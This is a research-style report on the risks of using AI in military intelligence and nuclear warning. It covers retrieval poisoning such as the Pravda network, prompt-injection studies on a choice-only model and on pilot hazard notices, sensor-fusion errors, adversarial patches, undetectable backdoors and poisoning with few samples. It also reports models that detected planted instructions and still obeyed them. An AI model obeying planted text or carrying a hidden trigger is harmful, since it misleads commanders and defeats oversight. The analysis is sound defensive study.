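Staff can disclose secrets by typing them into a public chatbot. Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026), in *Securing Intelligence*, cite the leak of Samsung's source code through ChatGPT. The provider receives the data because a user sent it, and the model may be working as intended. An approved platform and staff training reduce this risk but do little against injection. Gregory Touhill, a retired Air Force general, warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* that information entered into the wrong system cannot simply be erased.

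A model can also repeat material from its training data. Secrets in that data are spread through the model's weights, so administrators cannot restrict them to certain users or remove them by deleting a file. With retrieval, secrets stay in a document store, and the software can check who is asking before it fetches anything.

In March 2026, the models on the Pentagon's classified networks could read secret documents but had not been trained on them, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. The Pentagon was planning to train military versions on material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. Keeping documents in separate libraries would not restrict access to what those versions had learned, and a planted instruction might make the assistant reveal it without opening any file.

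## How corrupted inputs become false or missed warnings

An opponent can distort a warning by getting a false report into the system, without having to get data out as it would to steal secrets through an assistant. The report then has to survive retrieval, summary and sensor fusion to reach the commander. Each of those steps can remove the record of where the report came from, which is the detail most likely to expose it.

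### Planted reports and the Pravda network

Retrieval software usually converts the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers, then gives the model the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. This method checks whether a passage is about the right subject but not whether it is true.

Suppose an analyst asks whether missile launchers have left a certain garrison, and the software fetches ten pages. If *n* planted pages and *m* genuine ones match the question equally well, the expected number of planted pages among the ten is

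10 × *n* / (*n* + *m*)

Researchers call a subject with few reliable pages a *data void*. Villages near a front line and minor military units are often data voids. If a search picked ten pages at random from three genuine ones about a remote garrison and 40 posted by an opponent, about nine of the ten would be the opponent's. For a capital city with 4,000 genuine pages, the same 40 would put one planted page into roughly every tenth search. Search engines also weigh a site's reputation, so real results would usually be less lopsided.

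The best-documented attempt to feed models in this way is the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites launched in April 2022. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, counted more than 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab judges that the network is almost certainly meant to shape what language models write.

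Estimates of how often chatbots repeat the Pravda network's claims vary widely. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots and reported in March 2025 that they repeated the claims a third of the time. A peer-reviewed study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. In April 2025 its researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots, several times each and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, but only four answers used a Pravda link to back a false claim. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

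In the peer-reviewed study *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) found lower rates of propaganda than earlier small studies had suggested. Propaganda was especially rare when the questions resembled ordinary searches about Ukraine. Nearly all the Pravda citations came from narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered.

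This is less reassuring for an intelligence cell, whose questions are often narrow. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested models on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets ignore. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated the contested claim in about 70% of 128 answers. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 20%. The 70% figure is a worst case, because the researchers picked topics on which they expected the models to do badly.

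*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers that four AI assistants gave about Latvia's 2026 election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so data voids do not fully explain the citations. The assistants rarely identified the sources as state-affiliated, though the answers were generally factual. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations, and most of the rest came from openly Russian state media and institutions. An intelligence cell has good reason to search in its opponent's language, so the Russian figure is probably a better guide to its exposure than the English one.

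An opponent might do better with a few respectable-looking sites than with millions of crude articles. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims spread by a sanctioned Russian propaganda foundation. About one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, and another 31% used them without mentioning their origin. Demos describes a tactic of placing false material on credible-looking sites so that chatbots with web search will trust it.

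All these tests used civilian chatbots. A military assistant that retrieves only from a vetted document store would not fetch a Pravda page directly, although an analyst could paste a passage from one into a report. An administrator can also block known sites from retrieval, but DFRLab points out that blocking doesn't help once the pages have entered a model's training data.

### From one false report to a fused picture

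One of GDI's test questions was about a Russian state media claim that Russian troops had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, the kind of battlefield report an intelligence cell might check. GDI says the capture did not happen. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral answered the question eight times and gave a different answer each time. Some answers reported no evidence that the village had fallen, some attributed the claim to Russia, and some stated the capture as fact, so an analyst who asked once would have seen only one of these.

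Once an answer presents a claim as fact, the next piece of software cannot tell that the claim was uncertain. Suppose that, during a crisis, the missile launcher from the earlier example stays in its garrison. The opponent plants a story on a local news page that a missile convoy has driven into nearby woods, and dozens of other sites copy it. The opponent also parks a decoy at the edge of the trees.

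The cell's assistant retrieves ten pages, all copied from the same story, and writes that several local sources report launchers in the woods. Separately, the image detector marks the decoy as a possible launcher with a confidence of 0.4, too low to alert anyone. Because the text report and the image detection match in place and time, the fusion software merges them into one object and raises the object's confidence above the alert level. The commander sees a launcher on the map, apparently confirmed by two kinds of source. By the next morning, the assistant's summary is in the cell's own files, and the assistant retrieves it as an internal military document.

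Copies of one report can seem to confirm each other, a problem intelligence officers call *circular reporting*. Lawfare describes a civilian version in which a claim spreads across fringe outlets until AI systems that summarise those outlets reinforce it.

An opponent can produce a missed warning in the same way. If the launcher really has moved, the planted pages could describe a routine exercise that ended yesterday. The assistant would report the exercise, and the fusion software might then discard a weak image detection as leftover training equipment.

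No public evidence shows that a planted report has reached this stage in a military system, or that any deployed system lets a text summary raise an image detection's score. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, Hershkovitz (2026) argues that poisoned sources could distort intelligence assessments and targeting, but his four main cases are civilian.

### Models that can only choose from a list

A designer might try to stop false claims from spreading by having the model read the reports and choose from a fixed list, such as "launch", "no launch" and "unclear", instead of writing prose. The model could not then invent a source or send a message, but an attacker could still try to make it choose "launch".

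*Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) tested a model of this kind, TypeSafe AI's Jev, in September 2026. Jev reads a description of a situation and returns one of the permitted actions, with a probability for each, but generates no text. Wu and Lim adapted 510 cases from an existing benchmark of prompt injections. In each case, the model could finish the user's task, repeat the previous step, or take the action that the attacker requested in the planted text.

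The planted text raised the probability of the attacker's action by 0.043 on average, and Jev chose that action in nine cases, or 1.8%. Jev never chose it when the text included the common demand to ignore earlier instructions, which strengthens attacks on some text-generating models.

Wu and Lim then simulated an attacker who could see Jev's probabilities and rewrite the text 24 times in each case. They tested the best version five more times and counted the attack as successful if Jev chose the attacker's action in at least three of those tests. Successes rose from nine to 18 of the 510 cases (3.5%). In 488 cases, Jev never chose the attacker's action in the final tests.

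So restricting the model to fixed choices did not by itself make it resistant, but few attacks fully succeeded. The study doesn't show whether the restriction helped, because Wu and Lim did not run the same attacks on a text-generating model. They also tested only one version of one commercial product, on civilian tasks.

The attack succeeded in all 13 cases where the attacker's action started out almost level with the safe one or ahead of it. This is partly because nine of them had already produced the attacker's action before any rewriting. When the safe action had a clear lead and the planted text was only part of a longer record, the attack succeeded in one case out of 468. When the safe action led but the attacker had written most of what the model read, it succeeded in four out of 29.

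A warning model could face both kinds of weak case. In a crisis, the evidence for and against a launch may be nearly balanced, and a short intercepted message may consist almost entirely of the opponent's words. An opponent would not normally see a classified model's probabilities, so the 1.8% result is closer to its situation than the 3.5% result. An attack that doesn't change the model's choice could still matter if fusion software uses the probability, because a small increase could push the combined score over the alert threshold.

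### The probability that an alarm is true

Suppose the chance that a real attack starts in any given hour is *p* = one in a million. A sensor detects a share *d* = 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm with probability *f* = one in 10,000 in each hour. These round numbers are for illustration and do not describe any real system. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is true:

*P*(attack | alarm) = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

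With these numbers, the probability that an alarm is real is 0.00000099 / (0.00000099 + 0.0001), or about 1%. The sensor misses almost no attacks, but about 99 of every 100 alarms are false because false alarms come about every 14 months and attacks about once in 114 years.

Now add a second sensor with the same performance, whose errors are independent of the first one's. Both detect a real attack with probability *d*², or 98%. Both give a false alarm in the same hour with probability *f*², or one in 100 million, which is about once in 11,400 years. When both sound, the probability of a real attack is

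*d*²*p* / (*d*²*p* + *f*²(1 − *p*))

or about 99%.

The 99% figure holds only if the two channels' errors are independent. Suppose the satellite and radar data both pass through one AI model before they reach the display, and something corrupts the model so that it reports a launch on both channels. The officer sees two alarms and concludes that a launch is 99% likely. But one error caused both alarms, so the second adds no evidence, and the probability of a real launch is still about 1%. If an attacker can trigger the error at will, the probability is even lower.

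This matters even if the sensors share only some of their errors. The table shows how the probability of a real attack when both alarms sound depends on the fraction of each sensor's false alarms that comes from a step common to both.

| Share of false alarms from the common step | Probability that a double alarm is true |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 10% | 9% |
| All | 1% |

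If only one false alarm in a hundred comes from the common step, a double alarm is no better than a coin toss.

Nuclear warning uses different kinds of sensor for confirmation because two identical satellites might both make the same mistake. The US two-sensor rule is called *dual phenomenology* because the two systems must rely on different physical effects. Sunlight glinting off a cloud might look like a rocket to an infrared satellite, but it will not produce a missile track on a radar. Dual phenomenology does not protect against an error that arises after the two streams of data meet. Saltini and colleagues describe an existing US system that combines all the raw sensor feeds and analyses them automatically, so the streams already share some software, whether or not it involves machine learning.

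The requirement also makes an alert easier to prevent, because an opponent has to blind only one sensor, whereas causing an alert means deceiving both. Officers could still see the other sensor's alarm, but under a strict rule it would not count as a confirmed attack.

The formula also shows how much false reports from elsewhere can affect the interpretation of an alert. If they convince commanders that the chance of attack in the next hour is one in a thousand instead of one in a million, the probability they should assign to a single alarm being real rises from 1% to 91%. Commanders would be right to raise their estimate of the chance of attack in a real crisis, but planted reports can move it too far. According to Saltini and colleagues, US decision-support tools check reported missile tracks against intelligence databases. No public source indicates that those databases include AI summaries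 of web pages, but if they ever did, a false news story could affect how officers judge a radar track.

### Will a person catch the error?

The person who makes the final decision can correct a false display only if they notice that something is wrong and have other evidence to check it against.

Experiments suggest that people often fail to notice when an automated aid is wrong. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and all knew that the gauges were reliable. When the aid failed to point out an event, students with the aid responded to 59% of those events, and students without it responded to 97%. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. The first error corresponds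 to a missed warning and the second to a false one. But the participants were students in a laboratory, with much less training than warning officers and much less at stake.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, used a task closer to military work. In the experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then were offered advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Training might therefore help, although a short course could leave users knowing just enough to rely on AI too much. Most participants were not soldiers, and they worked alone, without the crews and procedures of a command centre.

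According to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, researchers at the Wharton business school found in January 2026 that users of language models spend less and less time checking the results. They call this "cognitive surrender". A former senior military official told the publication that the pace of deployment may have kept the Pentagon from monitoring its own staff for such effects.

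Noticing a problem is not enough if the other evidence has the same fault. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, a study of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), warn that analysts and policymakers who work with fused data often see only the output and may not know what data went into it or whether anyone has manipulated that data. A web search may not help, since people and AI systems both rely on Wikipedia and other public sources that, as Hershkovitz points out, an opponent can corrupt. In the probability example, a human check would count as a second sensor only if the person looked at something that did not pass through the model.

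### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Three Cold War incidents show how people have caught false alarms, though none involved an opponent trying to deceive the system.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the US air defence command NORAD and other command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack because test data simulating one had entered the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off, but within minutes officers had contacted the satellite and radar sites directly, and none had detected any missiles.

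On 3 June 1980, displays at the US bomber command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and soon many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing without any pattern, displays at different command posts did not match, and the warning sensors had detected nothing. Engineers later traced the fault to a failed chip in a communications computer. The computer constantly sent test messages in which the number of missiles should have been zero, but the chip inserted other digits. The same fault caused another false alarm three days later.

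On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radars, which could detect missiles only later in flight, found none. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected off high clouds looked like rocket exhaust.

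The 1983 error began in a sensor, and a different kind of sensor could expose it, although Petrov made his judgement before the radars could have shown whether there was an attack. In the two American cases, the sensors worked properly, but errors entered through the computers and communication lines that carried their data to the screens. Anyone relying on the affected displays could therefore be misled, no matter how many sensors supplied the data. The officers found the errors by bypassing the shared equipment and asking the sensor sites what they had detected.

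An AI fusion model would occupy a similar position to the equipment that failed in 1979 and 1980. Officers could still bypass it if the sensor sites kept their own displays and staff who could read them, but this would become harder if a military came to treat the model as the only practical way to interpret the raw data. Someone faking an attack would also try to avoid the clues that helped in those cases. For example, they would choose plausible numbers instead of the nonsensical ones that a random fault produced.

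These three incidents also don't reliably measure how often people catch errors, because in all of them people recognised the alarm as false before anyone launched a missile. If they had not, the alarm could have led to a launch.

### Distrust of a true warning

An opponent can benefit from a known weakness in a warning system without exploiting it. Suppose two sensors with fully independent errors both report a real attack, and the evidence supports a 99% probability of attack. If the commander has read that someone may have compromised the shared software, and guesses that this compromise causes a tenth of all false alarms, the table above gives a probability of 9%. The commander may then dismiss a true warning, even though the software is working perfectly. A convincing rumour of an attack on the model could be enough to cause this.

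Wehsener and colleagues found signs of such distrust in a tabletop exercise for a US State Department project. Participants, who included AI researchers and senior US officials, acted as national security advisers in a crisis among four fictional countries. They expressed more confidence in human advice than in machine advice, and often asked how they could know that nobody had poisoned their data. They worried most about this when a decision depended on a single system that fused several streams of data. Some were willing to leave the AI tools running during the crisis to check their accuracy, but not to use them.

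This seems to contradict the experiments on automation bias, but the settings were very different. The students had a routine task and an aid that was usually right. The players faced nuclear war with unfamiliar tools, in an exercise designed to make them discuss the risks of AI. The players also warned that decision-makers might overestimate a system's accuracy. The exercise did not measure the size of the gap in trust, and Wehsener and colleagues suggest further research on it. The same officers could well trust a system too much on ordinary days and too little in a crisis. Players similarly feared that leaders might mistrust the system when it is correct and trust it when it is wrong.

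For nuclear warning, doubting an alarm too much is often safer than trusting it too much, because true alarms are so rare. If a country's forces could survive a first strike, its leaders could wait for more evidence before responding. Leaders who fear losing their weapons on the ground are less able to wait. Wehsener and colleagues warn that loss of confidence in command systems could make commanders more inclined to use nuclear weapons before they lose them. In conventional war, automatically dismissing warnings is a worse policy, because attacks are more common and a missed warning may mean losing a base or a brigade.

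### The case that AI makes warning safer

Supporters of AI in warning systems point out that the existing systems make mistakes too. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to combine data from different sensors to reduce false alarms and confirm real threats faster, partly by telling warheads from decoys. General Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said AI could quickly analyse large streams of surveillance data and give commanders a single, comprehensive picture. Wehsener and colleagues say machine learning might detect unusual activity more accurately, including preparations to deploy nuclear weapons or invade a neighbour. A model that checked whether the sensors agreed might have flagged the nonsensical numbers of 1980 at once.

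The probability example gives some support to this view. If AI cut each sensor's false alarms tenfold, to one in 100,000 hours, the chance that a single alarm is true would rise from 1% to 9%. Crews would respond to far fewer false alarms, but a second independent sensor helps much more, raising the chance to 99%. If the AI also became a step common to both sensors and caused one double false alarm in a million hours, the chance that a double alarm is true would fall to about 50%.

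A developer could not rule out an error that occurs once in a million hours by ordinary testing, because a million hours is 114 years. Simulation can cover many more hours, but only with the kinds of input its designers thought of, and an attacker would look for others. The safety case is therefore stronger for a model that cleans up one sensor's data than for one that combines data from all the sensors, because the first can fail without corrupting the other sensors' reports.

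Supporters also argue that faster analysis gives people more time to think. Participants in the project by Wehsener and colleagues said AI in nuclear command must give decision-makers more time to check for false alarms and deliberate deception. RSIS is concerned about hasty precautions but accepts that faster warning can strengthen deterrence and readiness. If a model confirms a launch two minutes sooner, leaders can use those minutes to call the radar site or order a response.

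## Why these attacks are hard to detect

A common claim is that attacks on AI systems become harder to detect as the models grow more complex and harder to debug. In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study by the Atlantic Council and the office of NATO's chief scientist, Kunertova (2026) similarly argues that growing complexity makes foreign interference difficult to distinguish from a system failure.

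The claim combines three questions: whether attacks succeed more often against larger models, whether they are harder to spot in progress, and whether they are harder to diagnose afterwards. Larger models could be worse in one of these respects and better in another.

### Do larger models fall more often?

In 2022, larger models appeared easier to hijack through prompt injection. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025) reports tests from that year in which attackers hijacked the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, 24% of the time, and GPT-2, with 1.5 billion, only 8% of the time. One likely reason is that a model that can barely follow its operator's instructions can't follow an attacker's either. The pattern wasn't uniform, however, as the small GPT-3 model Babbage appeared more vulnerable than the larger Curie.

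In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested more systematically whether larger models are harder to fool. They trained models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion weights to sort text, for example into spam and ordinary email. They used each model's internals to compute ten extra tokens meant to flip its answer. On film reviews, this attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and a model with 12 billion weights less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference.

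Those models had no safety training. When Howe and colleagues trained models on attacks, the larger ones learned to resist from fewer examples, although training them took more computing power. If attacker and defender both doubled their computing power, the attacker gained, but this advantage shrank as the models grew.

Tests with planted instructions also show no steady trend with model size. Brooker (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment*, attacked seven open models with between 8 and 120 billion weights, and the success rates were all between 53% and 64%. The smallest model had the highest rate, but the rate for the second-largest was almost the same. In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), attacks succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 7 billion weights, 42.5% on one with 14 billion from the same family, and 27% on one with 8 billion from another family.

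Results are mixed on whether larger models are more vulnerable to prompt injection. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) studied models that rank search results and found that one type of attack generally worked better on larger models. Another type succeeded 99.9% of the time against the smallest model in one family, more often than against any larger model in that family. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports that small models followed instructions planted in web pages 4.2% of the time, medium-sized models 0.6% and large models 1.2%.

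A model's capability is a poor predictor of its vulnerability to prompt injection. For *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models long computer tasks with attacks hidden in the files and program output. Attack success rates ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%, and their correlation with scores on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning was −0.28, so capability accounted for about 8% of the variation (the square of the correlation). *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a similar correlation from a public hacking competition (−0.31), though it was not statistically significant. The competition's organisers concluded that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability.

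Prompt injection succeeded less often against newer models in 2026, which fits that conclusion. On Gray Swan's benchmark, for example, the success rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5% between two OpenAI models. OpenAI attributes the drop to training against an automated attacker. Developers rarely publish the size of their leading models, so these figures can't isolate the effect of size. But the newer models are more capable and attackers hijack them less often, contrary to the claim.

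### Spotting an altered image

One defence against adversarial examples is a second piece of software that rejects suspicious images. The computer scientist Florian Tramèr proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022) that building a reliable detector is nearly as hard as building a classifier that labels those images correctly.

Suppose a defender has a classifier and a detector that work perfectly together. They accept every clean image and label it correctly. If an attacker changes an image by no more than some distance *ε*, they either still label it correctly or reject it. Now the defender receives an image *z*, which an attacker may have made by changing a clean image *x* by up to *ε*/2. The defender searches all images within *ε*/2 of *z* for one that the detector accepts, and uses its label. The search will find at least one, because *x*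 itself is within range. Any accepted image *w* that it finds satisfies

distance(*x*, *w*) ≤ distance(*x*, *z*) + distance(*z*, *w*) ≤ *ε*/2 + *ε*/2 = *ε*

so its label must be correct. The defender has turned a perfect detector into a classifier that no change of up to *ε*/2 can fool. Tramèr's proof also covers imperfect detectors, which yield classifiers with similar error rates.

The search would take far too long to run, so nobody can build a practical classifier this way. But researchers can use the proof to check claims about detection. Tramèr applied it to 13 published detectors. In 11 cases, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any researchers had built, which suggests the tests used attacks that were too weak.

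The proof covers every possible change within a given distance, including changes nobody has tried. It doesn't rule out a detector that recognises one particular printed pattern. It applies to both small and large models, so it doesn't support the claim that detection is hard because models are complex.

Known adversarial patterns are easy to detect. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) pasted ten published adversarial patches into satellite images and trained a model to find them. On 1,029 test images, the model had an F1 score of 0.999, on a scale from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed patches and false alarms. A defender could run such a detector alongside the main detector, and a patch on a launcher's roof would draw attention to the launcher.

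Van Etten next made 24 patches for vehicles in drone images, most of them partly transparent to help them blend in. He trained a new patch detector on ten of them and tested it on all 24. The average F1 score fell to 0.68. That was still higher than the 0.55 that his vehicle detector scored on vehicles without patches, so a patch was usually easier to find than the vehicle it was meant to hide. Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were also easier to detect.

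Two black-and-white patches were exceptions, with F1 scores of only 0.13 and 0.12. One of these also hid vehicles better than any other patch, cutting the vehicle detector's score to 0.25. It was fully opaque, so faintness can't explain why the patch detector missed it. Van Etten suspects that the two patches looked too different from the ten in the training set. If he is right, an opponent who wants to avoid detection needs a new pattern more than a faint one. However, he pasted all the patches in digitally, and the desert test showed that a printed patch may not fool the vehicle detector.

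### Spotting a planted sentence

A planted sentence can look exactly like the text around it. Brooker tested this with the official notices that warn pilots about hazards such as closed runways. Each notice has coded fields and a line of free text. For example, the attacks paired codes for a closed runway with free text stating that it had reopened early. Many military reports also combine codes with free text, but this study covers only civil aviation.

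Crude attacks, which cited invented regulations or exemption codes, were easy to spot. Three of four commercial models rejected or flagged them in 87% to 97% of their answers. Brooker then wrote 24 attacks in the clipped style of genuine notices and added them to real ones. All seven models in this second test passed on some of the false information as fact, at rates ranging from 6% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 40% for GPT-6 Luna.

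Asking the models to list anything unusual did not help much by itself. Two of them listed an anomaly on each of 60 clean notices, often for trivial reasons such as incomplete coordinates. Brooker then told the models that free text cannot override the codes, and to report any text that contradicted the codes but ignore ordinary remarks. In a further test, the prompt also included the result of a keyword screen, which had missed the attacks and reported no conflict.

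| Model | Clean notices flagged, with the rule (of 60) | Attacks flagged, with the rule (of 40) | Attacks flagged, with the rule and a false all-clear (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 38 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34 | 39 | 37 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2 | 38 | 38 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 11 | 37 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 38 | 36 |
| qwen3.8-27b | 0 | 23 | 11 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 (of 59) | 18 | 13 |

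The five commercial models flagged far more attacks than the two open ones at the bottom of the table. On this evidence, more capable models are better at spotting an attack as it happens, at least when they know what to look for. Six of the seven models were less likely to flag an attack when the prompt included the false all-clear, but the same prompt also gave them a minimum severity rating worked out from the codes, which may also have contributed. Brooker ran each test only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

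A model may follow a planted instruction even after detecting it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* describes models that warned the user about such an instruction and then carried it out. Some monitoring software reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

Even experts may disagree about whether an attack has worked. Two professional pilots labelled 142 outputs from Brooker's first round of tests without knowing which prompts contained attacks. They gave the same label in only 47% of the cases he analysed. In 48 outputs, the model had passed on an invented authority or permission, usually next to a correct risk rating. One pilot counted 98% of these as compromised and the other 14%. The first thought that a crew should never see a false authority, while the second cared mainly about whether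 the rating was right. An intelligence cell would have to decide whether such outputs count as compromised before it could measure how often its monitoring fails.

### Backdoors and poisoned training data

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger, so the model passes them.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proved that a dishonest company could train a model for a client and leave a backdoor that the client has no practical way to find. The paper's first method uses digital signatures, which let a computer check who issued a piece of software. The company adds a hidden check that changes the model's answer when fine details of the input contain a valid signature. Only someone with the secret key can produce such a signature,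 so a client who can only send inputs and look at the answers would have to break the signature scheme to find the backdoor.

A client who could inspect the model might notice the first method's signature check. A signature also requires exact values, which paint on a launcher would be unlikely to produce through a camera, so this method suits an attacker who can edit files. The second method hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data, but the proof covers only certain simple types of network. Both results rest on standard assumptions that some mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. They show that no inspection method can be guaranteed to find every backdoor, however small the model, but not that real models contain such backdoors.

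An attacker with no role in training a model can try to plant a backdoor through its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, even though the largest model had trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. Hershkovitz estimates that the poisoned documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

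If the attacker needs the same number of documents while the training set grows, the documents become harder to find. Suppose *k* of *N* documents are poisoned and an inspector reads *n* of them at random. The probability of finding at least one poisoned document is about

1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)ⁿ

An inspector who reads 10,000 documents from a set of 10 million that includes 250 poisoned ones has a 22% chance of finding at least one of the 250. If the same 250 are among 200 million, the chance is about 1%. This supports the claim that scale makes attacks harder to spot, although the cause is the amount of data, not the complexity of the network. Gibberish output is also easy to notice, and it is unclear whether so few documents could teach a much larger model something subtle, such as playing down one army's movements.

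*AutoDetect*, a 2025 study by Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at TNO, found an image detector hard to poison. The researchers collected 1,456 public images of tanks, military trucks and civilian cars. They added a small patch to some of the training images and relabelled those images "military truck", so that the patch would later trigger that label. The attack succeeded at most 10% of the time with 20% of the images poisoned, and at most 39% with 30% poisoned. At 40% it reached 52%, but the detector's F1 score on clean images had fallen from 0.94 to 0.72, which a routine test would reveal. The poisoned detectors also mislabelled many clean images, so the wrong labels may have done more damage than the patch.

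AutoDetect finds the patched images before training. It uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress ordinary photographs and rebuild them. The network rebuilds familiar scenes well and strange patterns badly, so a small area with an unusually large error may contain a patch. Liezenga and colleagues measured the probability that AutoDetect rates a randomly chosen poisoned image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 0.5. For a patch 25 pixels wide, the probability was 0.941 on the military images and 0.965 on a large civilian set.

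On the civilian set, the score dropped to 0.503 for a patch 10 pixels wide. The researchers question whether such small patches affect a detector enough to matter, but the 39% success rate came from a patch of that size. They also inserted all the patches digitally, and most of the military pictures were taken from the ground. Because AutoDetect examines only the images, a more complex detector would not make the patches harder for it to find.

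Half of the images in these detection tests were poisoned. A careful attacker would need a much smaller share if the 250-document result had an equivalent for images. Suppose a method correctly classifies 95% of clean images and 95% of poisoned ones. If it screened 100,000 images, 250 of them poisoned, it would flag about 240 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones, and someone would have to check them all.

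### A good average score

Testers can also miss a poisoned model because they check only its overall accuracy, which is

accuracy = Σ *βᵢaᵢ*

Suppose *βᵢ* is the share of test examples in class *i*, and *aᵢ* is the model's accuracy on that class. If the model stops recognising class *i* altogether, its overall accuracy falls by *βᵢaᵢ*, which is at most *βᵢ*. If missile launchers make up 1% of the test images, a model that can no longer recognise any of them loses at most one percentage point of overall accuracy.

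Dahme (2025) makes this argument in *Poisoned Acoustics* and tests it on a model that identifies vehicles by sound. The data set had about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne, of which 84.4% were of cars and 2.7% were of trucks. Dahme changed the labels of 48 truck recordings to "car". These made up 0.5% of the whole set but about a quarter of the truck recordings used for training. The resulting model identified 95.7% of trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy remained at 87.6%.

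This result needs to be replicated. A model that called everything a car would score about 84%, so 87.6% is not impressive. Missing nearly all the trucks should have lowered accuracy by up to 2.6 percentage points, yet accuracy did not change. Perhaps the original model was already poor at recognising trucks, or the poisoned one happened to do better on other vehicles. Judging from the percentages, each test appears to have included only 39 trucks. Whatever the explanation, missed trucks cannot lower overall accuracy by more than their share of the test set.

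An easy remedy for this attack is to score each class separately, which would reveal a model that had stopped recognising trucks or launchers. Dahme points out that separate scores would not reveal a backdoor that activates only when triggered.

### Tracing a fault afterwards

The engineers who traced the false alarms of June 1980 to a failed chip knew what each part of the computer was supposed to do. A programmer looking for a fault in ordinary code has the same advantage. She can run the program again with the same input, stop it halfway and check whether the values are still correct, then repeat on the half that contains the fault. If the program runs a million steps in order, about 20 such checks are enough to find the fault, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million.

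Engineers can't trace an error in a neural network by checking each step against a specification, because no specification gives the correct intermediate values. A typical language model with 10 billion weights performs about 20 billion multiplications and additions for each token. Changing some of the weights to correct one answer may alter many others. A network with 10 million weights has the same problem on a smaller scale. Replacing ordinary code with any neural network therefore makes diagnosis much harder, while making the network larger probably adds less difficulty.

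Investigators can still experiment with the input. Suppose the intelligence cell discovers that its morning summary of forty source items left out the 4th Brigade. It could rerun the assistant with a different item removed each time and see when the brigade reappears. If the omission depended on several items together, there could be up to 2⁴⁰ combinations to test, or about a trillion.

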